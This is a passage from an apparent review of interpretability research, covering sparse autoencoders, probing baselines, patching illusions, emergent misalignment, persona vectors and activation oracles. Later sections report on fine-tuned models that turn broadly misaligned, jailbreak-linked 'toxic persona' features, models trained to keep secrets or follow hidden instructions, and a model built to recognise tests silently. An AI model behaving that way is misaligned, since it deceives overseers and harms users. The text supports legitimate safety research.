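To test completeness, Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger ones into smaller ones, a method they called stitching. A latent that reduces the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction error when added carries information the smaller one lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information already in the smaller dictionary and should replace an existing latent instead.

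Trying every combination would have taken too long, so as a shortcut, a latent counted as new if its direction had a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary had no similar latent. On text where that latent was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

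The larger dictionaries also contained latents that merged separate features, like the "red triangle" latent. With three colours and three shapes, the sparsity penalty favours nine latents for the combinations over six for the individual colours and shapes, because each coloured shape then activates one latent instead of two. To look for such mergers, the group trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and German.

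Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts found by the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The latents are often not atomic, but the meta-SAE didn't find a complete set of atomic parts either. The study covered only two models and no very large dictionaries. Bussmann and Michael Pearce were independent researchers, and their coauthors worked at Durham University, Decode Research, Apollo Research and Google DeepMind.

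The evidence on uniqueness came from EleutherAI's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Latents have no natural order, so the researchers matched them using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the items of two lists to maximize their total similarity. They called a latent shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

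By this measure, two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the share was 30%. Even across nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the others. Many of these were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a higher explanation score than most latents. So one training run misses real patterns that another would find.

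How much sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds agree depends on their design. Earlier studies had found over 90% overlap on GPT-2 with smaller ReLU autoencoders, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that autoencoders trained with the original L1 penalty agree more than TopK ones. Agreement also rose with more training and fell with more latents. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every autoencoder in the first Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, which probably inflated the match between latents across layers that another group had reported.

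### No consistent gain over simple probes

A dictionary that isn't canonical could still be useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on probing, the most common practical use of activations. Kantamneni and Engels, then at MIT, did the work in MATS, with Neel Nanda as senior author.

The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B, then repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For the autoencoder probe, they converted the activation at the last token to latents, kept the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, and trained a simple classifier on those. The five baselines used the raw activations and ranged from logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, to small neural networks.

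Someone who tries enough methods will find one that wins on the test data by luck. To avoid this, the researchers let validation data choose the best method for each task, then scored that method on separate test data. They did this once with autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without them. They expected autoencoders to help most when the training data was poor:

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Effect of autoencoder probes |
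|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: balanced classes, up to 1,024 examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight loss on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Eight tasks, for example with the text translated | Often worse than logistic regression |

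A latent described as firing on mentions of living rooms classified English sentences almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.99 (0.5 is chance). When the researchers translated the sentences into French, this fell to 0.64 because the latent responded to the English phrase but not the French one, which a reader would not have expected from its description.

Anthropic reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes slightly beat ordinary ones on a biology task. The autoencoder probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, and the baseline used the highest value of each raw activation entry. Single entries of an activation vector mean little, so this weakened the baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method, the autoencoder's win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6% of tasks, but it fell to 8.7% after they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to.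 These percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, although the paper gives 60 tasks for this comparison, so each figure depends on only a handful of tasks.

A post about the paper, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes several cases in which autoencoders looked promising but showed no advantage after the researchers searched harder for a baseline. The researchers had hoped autoencoders would do better. They also found that newer designs, up to and including Matryoshka, improved probing too little to distinguish from noise.

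The paper provides strong evidence about probing but weaker evidence about anything else. It also acknowledges that even a perfect list of features might give a probe only a mild advantage, in which case the test could not have shown much.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from tests of whether autoencoders help detect harmful requests, including disguised ones.

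The team trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. The test set also contained harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous sentence into capital letters. The team expected a probe on a few meaningful latents to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and therefore transfer better.

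An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. No single latent could fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 latents did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions scored up to 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the reconstruction was losing relevant information.

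The team concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. It gave lower priority to fundamental research on them. The probing result alone would not have justified this decision, but other groups had reported similarly disappointing results with unlearning and steering.

Smith and colleagues still thought autoencoders were useful for some tasks, especially exploring a puzzling failure when nobody knows what to look for. In their own project, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to detect question marks, which separated the two sets because only the harmless one contained questions. They fixed the data, which also helped the linear probe, so the final comparison understates what the autoencoder contributed.

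Later in 2025, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and others made this defence in general terms in a paper titled "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts". Their argument explains most of the results above. Anyone who already knows the concept can label examples and train a probe, which will usually do better than a sparse autoencoder. When the concept is unknown, there is nothing to label, but the autoencoder's dictionary at least offers candidates.

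But a probe can also help with discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed from an autoencoder latent that AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended in a full stop and human ones in a space. They later ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it fired mostly on punctuation, which could have led them to the same conclusion. The autoencoder still has the advantage of separating several patterns at once, while a probe gives one direction.

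### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

The criticism is now part of the standard account. Barez and colleagues devote a section of their survey to how autoencoders fail, covering dead and duplicated features, absorption, splitting, instability across seeds, and doubts about whether training can identify the right features at all. They separate two research orientations, "pragmatic" interpretability, which judges a method by how it performs on a task, and "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete understanding. Nanda had already moved from the ambitious to the pragmatic approach by July 2025, when he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that interpretability would not by itself provide high confidence that a model is safe.

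Researchers are still testing basic claims about sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026) examines whether they beat random baselines. By October, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had argued that an autoencoder can behave well even if its features are not reproducible, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) had reported hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in the latents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's result and the paper by Peng and others.

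Researchers originally hoped that one dictionary would list a model's true features, but most of those who tested this have abandoned the idea. They now treat a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations, and training with a different dictionary size or random seed gives another. Laboratories still train and use autoencoders on that basis, for example in Gemma Scope 2 and Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

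### The subspace illusion

Activation patching is supposed to show where a model keeps information. Patching a whole layer is crude, so researchers began to patch single directions. With x for the activation in the current run, s for the activation stored from another run and v for a direction of length 1, the patch is

x_new = x + ((s − x) · v) v

Distributed alignment search, a popular method, uses training to find a direction v that changes the model's answer as desired. In late 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange, MATS fellows working with Nanda, showed that the model does not always store the relevant feature along v. Atticus Geiger, who had led the method's development, joined them as an author of the published version.

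To illustrate the problem, suppose a network receives a number a and stores it as (a, 0, a). It outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output equals a. The first entry holds the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it is always zero. Only the third both holds the input and affects the output.

With an input of 1 the activation is (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 it is (5, 0, 5). Patching the first run from the second along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) changes the activation to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although the network normally computes its answer from the third entry, which the patch leaves unchanged. The patch works by adding half the difference between the first entries to the second entry, which is normally dormant.

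Makelov and his co-authors found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. It lay in an MLP layer outside the Redwood circuit, but patching it still changed which name the model rated more likely. Much of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the rest of the model. They found illusions of the same kind in factual recall. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed their checks, where the known circuit had led them to expect one.

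In January 2024, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others published a reply arguing that the definition of an illusion was too broad and would reject explanations that Makelov's group itself considered sound. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. Almost any direction that tracks a feature in those neurons will lie partly in these dimensions. Wu and colleagues also attributed the observed illusions to how Makelov's group had trained and evaluated the directions, though they credited the paper with advancing the field.

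The three-number example still holds after the reply, which is mainly about how often such cases arise in practice and what to call them. A successful patch along a trained direction is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed. The evidence is stronger if the effect remains after removing the inert part, or if other evidence already points to that location.

### Errors that looked pathological

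In March 2024 Wes Gurnee, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a test of autoencoders for GPT-2 small. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. The change, measured by KL divergence, was roughly 2 to 4.5 times as large, depending on the layer. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors "pathological", ruled out shrinkage as the cause and asked others to replicate the finding.

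Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim tested the comparison later that year. A random direction is a weak baseline because a model's real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most. Suppose the model responds strongly to only 1 direction in 100. A random change puts, on average, 1% of its squared length in that direction. An autoencoder's error is the part of a real activation that it fails to reconstruct, so it will naturally put more there.

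Lee and Heimersheim built a baseline from perturbations that vary the way real activations do. Compared with this baseline, the reconstruction errors no longer looked pathologically harmful. Gurnee's measurements were correct, but the alarming interpretation depended on the baseline he used. The correction doesn't make the errors harmless, and the loss of information that Smith and colleagues measured a year later is a separate finding.

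### Compressed computation

A stronger version of the superposition hypothesis holds that a model can also compute on more features than it has neurons. In early 2025 researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, presented a toy model that seemed to do this, and used it to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The model had 50 neurons and had to return x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. It did better than a network that gave each neuron one input and ignored the other 50 inputs.

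Jai Bhagat, Sara Molas Medina and Giorgi Giglemiani reinterpreted the result later that year with Heimersheim, who had worked on the original model. Their explanation starts with how the model embeds its 100 inputs, as random vectors in a stream of 1,000 numbers. The model reads its outputs along the same vectors. Two random vectors of 1,000 numbers aren't quite at right angles, and typically overlap by about 0.03. An input of 1 therefore also leaks about 0.03, positive or negative, into each of the other 99 outputs before the neurons do anything.

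The training target has no such leaks, so the neurons can reduce the error by cancelling them. With E for the embedding matrix, their real task is to produce

ReLU(x) + (I − EᵀE) x

The second term mixes the inputs together. When Bhagat and his co-authors removed it, the network lost its advantage over the simple strategy of serving half the inputs. When they made the term larger, the advantage grew. They concluded that the model was probably exploiting the mixing term, not computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. Larger networks may still compute in superposition, but the toy model is no longer evidence that they do.

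### Why the results failed

Weak baselines explain both the pathological errors result and the apparent success of autoencoder probes. The original measurements were sound, but stronger baselines removed most of each effect. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that researchers should put as much effort into the baseline as into the new method.

Toy settings can also mislead researchers. In Chanin's artificial data, features were recovered perfectly when they were independent, but a single dependency between them broke recovery. Success on simple data was therefore weak evidence about language, where such dependencies are everywhere. The compressed computation model failed because of a term that its designers had not meant to include. Small models are still valuable, because the critics could not have isolated the cause of each failure so cleanly in larger ones.

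An intervention can also create the effect it is meant to detect, as in subspace patching. Nanda gave Wiblin another example, from a study by David Bau's group that edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model gave directions to Rome, which suggested that the researchers had changed a stored fact. Later work found that mentioning the tower could make the model name Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace. The edit had probably added a new fact strong enough to override the old one. Circuit faithfulness scores have a related weakness because they depend on how researchers remove the rest of the model.

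Two other corrections had more to do with interpretation. The rival accounts of group multiplication fit much of the same evidence. Arditi and colleagues had presented the refusal direction as an existence proof, but readers took it to be the only such direction.

This section covers only published failures. Kantamneni and colleagues searched for earlier papers in which autoencoders failed to help on a practical task and knew of only two. The DeepMind team released its results as informal notes because it did not consider them suitable for a paper. Volunteers and fellows have even less reason to write up a project that did not work, and a programme of a few months leaves them little time to do so. Nobody knows how many failed projects went unpublished, so the published corrections can't be used to estimate a failure rate for independent research or for the laboratories.

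## Fellowship research done with the laboratories, 2025 to 2026

Most of the fellows described so far lived on charitable grants, although many of their mentors worked at laboratories. In 2025 Anthropic started its own fellowship. The company pays the fellows, covers their computing costs and provides mentors from its staff, who pitch the projects.

Anthropic announced the Anthropic Fellows Program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would work full-time for six months from March 2025 without becoming its employees. Under the original terms in *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program*, fellows received $2,100 a week and shared a budget of about $10,000 per person per month for research costs. All projects had to use public APIs (paid access to a model over the internet) and open-source models. Fellows therefore got ideas and weekly meetings from Anthropic, but no access to Claude's weights.

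By late 2026 the programme had taken in more than 200 fellows, and each fellowship lasted four months. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. It also slightly loosened its rule on models, saying fellows would "primarily" use external infrastructure. Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship and that over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company full-time.

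These fellows still count as independent under the employment rule. But the laboratory has a say in both the research question and the funding, so it matters more than before who did which part of a project.

### Circuit-tracer

Anthropic developed its circuit tracing method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights outsiders can't obtain. On 29 May 2025, two months after the papers on the method, Anthropic announced circuit-tracer, a library that builds the same kind of attribution graph for open models, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Two Anthropic Fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the library, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, and the graphs for Gemma use transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope.

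A user types a prompt and gets a graph of the latents that led to the model's next token. They can group and label the latents, share the graph, and change a latent's value to see whether the output changes as the graph implies. That last step is important because the graph describes a simplified stand-in for the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the model itself. By the release, the team had used the tools to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

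Hanna and his co-authors also adapted the method to ordinary single-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) follows this adaptation and applies it to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images. The team trained its own transcoders for the model, and human experts derived the final circuits from the graphs.

The clearest evidence that others depend on circuit-tracer is that *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a tool for comparing attribution graphs before and after someone edits a fact in the model, requires version 0.4.1 of the library to compute new graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) calls circuit-tracer the open-source reference implementation, and *CLT-Forge* (2026), a later library for cross-layer transcoders, cites it.

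Reading the graphs is slow, and some newer papers try to automate it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to group and label the latents, and tests this on 15 reference graphs from Hanna and others. The method is crude because it ignores which layer and token a latent belongs to, and the test covers only one model. The other tools also have limited coverage. For example, Circuit-Diff's public version works only with Gemma 2 2B.

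### Two explanations of emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Betley and others found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it misbehave on questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators and recommending crimes. They called this emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) quotes 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

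In June 2025 the MATS fellows Ed Turner and Anna Soligo proposed an account of what changes inside the model, and OpenAI proposed its own. Ed Turner is not the Alexander Turner who worked on steering vectors.

Turner and his co-authors first made the effect easier to study. They reproduced it in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and with 14 billion parameters they got 40% misaligned answers while 99% of answers stayed coherent. They also shrank the fine-tuning itself. LoRA, a common cheap method, leaves a model's weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In its smallest form, rank 1, the addition to one weight matrix W consists of just two vectors, a and b:

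output = W x + b (a · x)

Training can only add a multiple of the direction b to this matrix's output, and that multiple depends on the input x. Even this limited change was enough to make a model broadly misaligned.

Soligo and her co-authors then computed a direction for misalignment by subtracting the average activation over aligned answers from the average over misaligned ones, much as Arditi's group had done for refusal. Adding this direction to an aligned model's activations made the model misaligned. Removing it from several misaligned models, including ones fine-tuned on other data, made them more aligned. The directions they extracted from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. They also found vectors for particular kinds of misalignment.

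In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI first tested for emergent misalignment in more settings. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, and every dataset caused broad misalignment. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones. The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when reinforcement learning rewarded incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so this result suggests that training drew on something already present in the model.

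To find out what, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text:

1. They recorded the latents' average activations on a set of test questions, before and after fine-tuning.
2. They ranked the latents by how much they had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
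4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten.

The strongest latent, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several others concern sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pre-training, including bad ones. They suggest that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the bad characters, because they make those answers more likely, and that this also brings out the rest of the characters' behaviour.

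The rise in the toxic persona latent separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. This evidence is limited because the researchers had ranked the latents using nine of those misaligned models, though they report that one model is enough to find the most relevant latents. The results from datasets that mixed good and bad examples are stronger. The latent rose noticeably when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

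| | MATS fellows | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Small open models | GPT-4o and o3-mini |
| How they found directions | Average over misaligned answers minus average over aligned ones | Autoencoder latents that rose after fine-tuning |
| Main finding | One general direction shared by different fine-tunes | Ten latents, the strongest a "toxic persona" |
| Causal test | Adding and removing the direction | Steering with each latent in both directions |

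Neither group's main result depended on the other's. Wang and colleagues describe the MATS papers as concurrent work that corroborates their own, but they also cite Soligo's paper, along with Arditi's on refusal, as evidence that a few directions can control broad behaviour. The OpenAI team relied on earlier outside work for its methods, citing Cunningham for autoencoders, Turner and Panickssery for steering, and nostalgebraist for the logit lens. Aleksandar Makelov, a core contributor to the OpenAI paper, had shown as a MATS fellow how patching along a direction can give misleading results.

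Taking a difference between averages requires examples of the behaviour and gives one direction with no label, while the autoencoder also gave a readable guess about what the direction meant. Wang and colleagues say that autoencoders got them to results faster than simpler methods. Three months earlier, DeepMind's team had become more sceptical of autoencoders. The task suited autoencoders unusually well, because the researchers already knew which behaviour to explain but not which concepts lay behind it.

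OpenAI also found that a small amount of good data reversed the misalignment. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, a misaligned GPT-4o scored 0.1% on the misalignment test. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, with a score of 0.5%.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activation fell most after fine-tuning. The one that fell furthest seems to represent the model's usual assistant character and is most active on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the latents that best restored good behaviour caused little bad behaviour when suppressed, so the post describes them as protective.

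### Persona vectors

Persona vectors extend steering to character traits and came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program. They were introduced in 2025 by Chen, Andy Arditi, who had led the work on the refusal direction, and others. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) emphasises that the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. For "evil", one can write some system prompts that tell the model to be evil and others that tell it to be kind. Subtracting the average activations under the kind prompts from those under the evil prompts gives the trait's vector. Panickssery had used the same subtraction in 2023, but she needed hundreds of multiple-choice questions for each behaviour. Automating the contrast makes it easy to produce a vector for a new trait.

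The vector can also show how fine-tuning changes a model. Run the same prompts through the model before and after, and measure how far the average activation has moved along v, scaled to length 1:

shift = (average after − average before) · v

Suppose the trait's vector v is (0.8, 0.6) and fine-tuning moves the average activation from (1, 2) to (3, 2.5). The shift towards the trait is 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.9. If another dataset moved the average to (1.3, 1.6), the shift along v would be 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, although the activations had moved. Chen and her co-authors found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models along such vectors, and argued that these shifts could account for emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning, subtracting the vector while the model runs can suppress the trait.

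According to the textbook, other researchers built on the method by extracting ten vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions used in psychology, and found that they could combine the vectors by adding them.

### How the misalignment directions fared in 2026

In a follow-up, the MATS fellows Soligo and Turner and their colleagues asked why fine-tuning generalises so widely. A model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad medical advice or to behave badly in general, and both would fit the training data. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict that models would learn to behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. Soligo and Turner wrote the paper with Senthooran Rajamanoharan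 and Neel Nanda, both known for their work at Google DeepMind. It appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, as did the OpenAI paper by Wang and colleagues.

The paper repeats the claim that different fine-tunes converge on the same direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this at the University of Chicago with a wider range of training data. The fellows' three datasets, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, all consist of people asking for advice. Li and colleagues added insecure code, and rewrote other data as code without changing its content. They then compared the directions across all layers:

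| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

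They also removed the insecure-code direction from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, and the model became more misaligned. The shared direction therefore exists for data of a similar format but is not general. A monitor built on one direction could miss a model that became misaligned through training on different data.

Li and colleagues offer a simpler predictor. The closer a test question lies to the training data in the original model's activations, the worse the fine-tuned model behaves on it, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They computed this on groups of up to 20 questions and at the best layer, and both choices inflate the correlation. Their automatic judge also agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of about 0.6). Models given a system prompt telling them to be evil showed no such pattern. This is evidence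 against the idea that fine-tuning just switches on an evil character, though a persona vector could still be a useful gauge.

Other tests support parts of OpenAI's account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn repeated the autoencoder comparison on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Fine-tuning strengthened latents for sarcasm, deception and jailbreak characters, and steering with a single latent made up to 62% of answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these latents, and the results included recurring stories about villains and domination.

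Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, an independent researcher, found the structure in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read identical answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious, and took the main directions in which its activations differed. When he removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size changed nothing. Removing his directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The result shows that learning depended on those directions, but it doesn't offer a way to teach the narrow behaviour without the misalignment. All his measurements come from one model.

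*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows why controls like his are essential. It translated misalignment directions from one family of models to another. These reduced one kind of misbehaviour by 13 to 46 points, but random directions reduced it about as much. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five most important attention heads were the same in three separately fine-tuned models.

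Researchers also dispute how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples, as OpenAI's had, but that differences in response length explained most of the recovery. With the lengths evened out, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper did not test OpenAI's model, but its finding is a reason to check for the same artefact there. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and training methods, and its explanation as contested.

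### Activation oracles

The methods described so far return a direction, a token or a graph, which a person then has to interpret. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. Pan and others had already trained such models in 2024, before the fellowship work, and called the task LatentQA. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, asked whether broader training would produce a general-purpose tool.

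The oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned with LoRA. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, one for each activation vector. After the second layer, the researchers add the vector v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

h_new = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. A vector v of (0, 20) is then rescaled to (0, 5) and added to h, so h_new is (3, 9). A v of (0, 2) gives the same h_new, so the oracle can take activations from different layers, or differences between two models, without any adjustment.

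Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about a hidden system prompt. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it predicted the words before or after the place where the activations came from. These prediction examples need no labels, so they can be made from any text. Training took 10 GPU hours for Qwen3 8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

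Three of the tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret, and the table shows two of those tests. For the tests on fine-tuning changes and invented people, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned the models themselves. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model.

| Task | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name the secret word a model gives hints about | 21% | 4% for the best interpretability method |
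| Find a hidden instruction the model is following | 59% | 52% for the best interpretability method |
| Say how a model's fine-tuning changed it | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 for a method tuned to the task |
| Recall facts about invented people from their names (open models) | about 14% | about 5% for an untrained copy |

However, a simple method that uses no activations did better on one of the three secret-keeping tasks. It had the model complete a user message beginning with words like "The secret is". The fine-tuning task was also a weaker test of misalignment than it appears, because only one of its six models showed emergent misalignment. A score of 2, given for naming the topic of the training data, may therefore have been close to the maximum.

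The oracles often guess wrong, and they answer even when they have little evidence because their training didn't teach them to express doubt. Their answers also don't show how the model arrived at anything, and Karvonen and colleagues describe the approach as trading mechanistic understanding for convenience. They found that simply prompting a model worked well for detecting hallucinations.

Adam Karvonen led the project as a MATS fellow, designed the tool on open models, built the training code and ran most of the experiments. Academics and staff of Truthful AI, a research organisation, contributed some of the others. Owain Evans of Truthful AI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic jointly supervised the project. Three co-authors affiliated with Anthropic did all the work on the company's commercial model Claude Haiku 3.5, where the oracle recalled 35% of the facts about invented people. One of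 the three was Subhash Kantamneni, who had tested autoencoder probes as a MATS fellow.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists later complaints that oracles hallucinate, give vague answers and offer no way to verify them. It also raises a measurement problem, because an oracle could reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, without finding anything the text doesn't already reveal. Using invented people partly guards against this, because the facts about them never appear in the prompt. The paper proposes better conversational training data, activations from several layers at once and a stronger injection. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

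Other researchers have begun to use oracles on a question the laboratories care about. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model built to recognise tests without saying so. The researchers took activations from three depths in the model and asked an oracle, trained by Karvonen's original recipe, whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They asked with the options in both orders because an oracle, like other language models, may favour the one it reads last.

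## Whether independent research led or followed the laboratories

By 2025 fellows and laboratory staff were writing papers together, which makes it hard to say who led. The evidence since about 2023 best fits the view that the two sides are one network, in which laboratory staff train the fellows and then hire some of them. It is also plausible that outsiders mostly followed, because their vocabulary and many of their questions came from Chris Olah's teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, or that they led, because several important methods that laboratories now use appeared first on forums or in fellowship papers.

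### The dates

The table compares publication dates for eleven subjects on which both independent researchers and laboratories published. The laboratory dates are those of public documents, so a company may have used a method internally before the date listed.

| Subject | Outside the laboratories | At a laboratory | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | August 2020 | July 2026, Anthropic's Jacobian lens | Reuse by Anthropic; OpenAI had credited it in 2025 |
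| Grokking | 2023, how one network does it | 2022, OpenAI's discovery | Outsiders explained a laboratory's finding |
| Attribution patching | 2023 | 2024, Google DeepMind's AtP* | Reuse, by a team that Neel Nanda had joined |
| Steering with contrasting prompts | May 2023 | 2025, Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reuse and hires |
| Sparse autoencoders on language models | June to September 2023 | October 2023, Anthropic | Parallel work, with comments in both directions |
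| Refusal direction | April 2024 | Later in 2024, Meta's training method | Reuse |
| Transcoders for tracing circuits | June 2024 | March 2025, Anthropic's circuit tracing | Mixed: Anthropic staff had already suggested the idea |
| Matryoshka autoencoders | December 2024 | December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 | Reuse, with Nanda as adviser |
| Autoencoder probes against simple probes | Early 2025 | March 2025, Google DeepMind | Parallel work; Nanda supervised one project and led the team behind the other |
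| Attribution graphs | May 2025, a library by two fellows | March 2025, Anthropic | Anthropic supervised and paid the fellows |
| Directions behind emergent misalignment | June 2025 | June 2025, OpenAI | Parallel work, as OpenAI acknowledged |

Outsiders published first on six subjects, a laboratory published first on two, and both published at about the same time on three. These totals overstate how often outsiders led, because the table covers only subjects they worked on. It leaves out Anthropic's 2022 work on superposition and its 2024 extraction of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and outsiders had nothing comparable to either.

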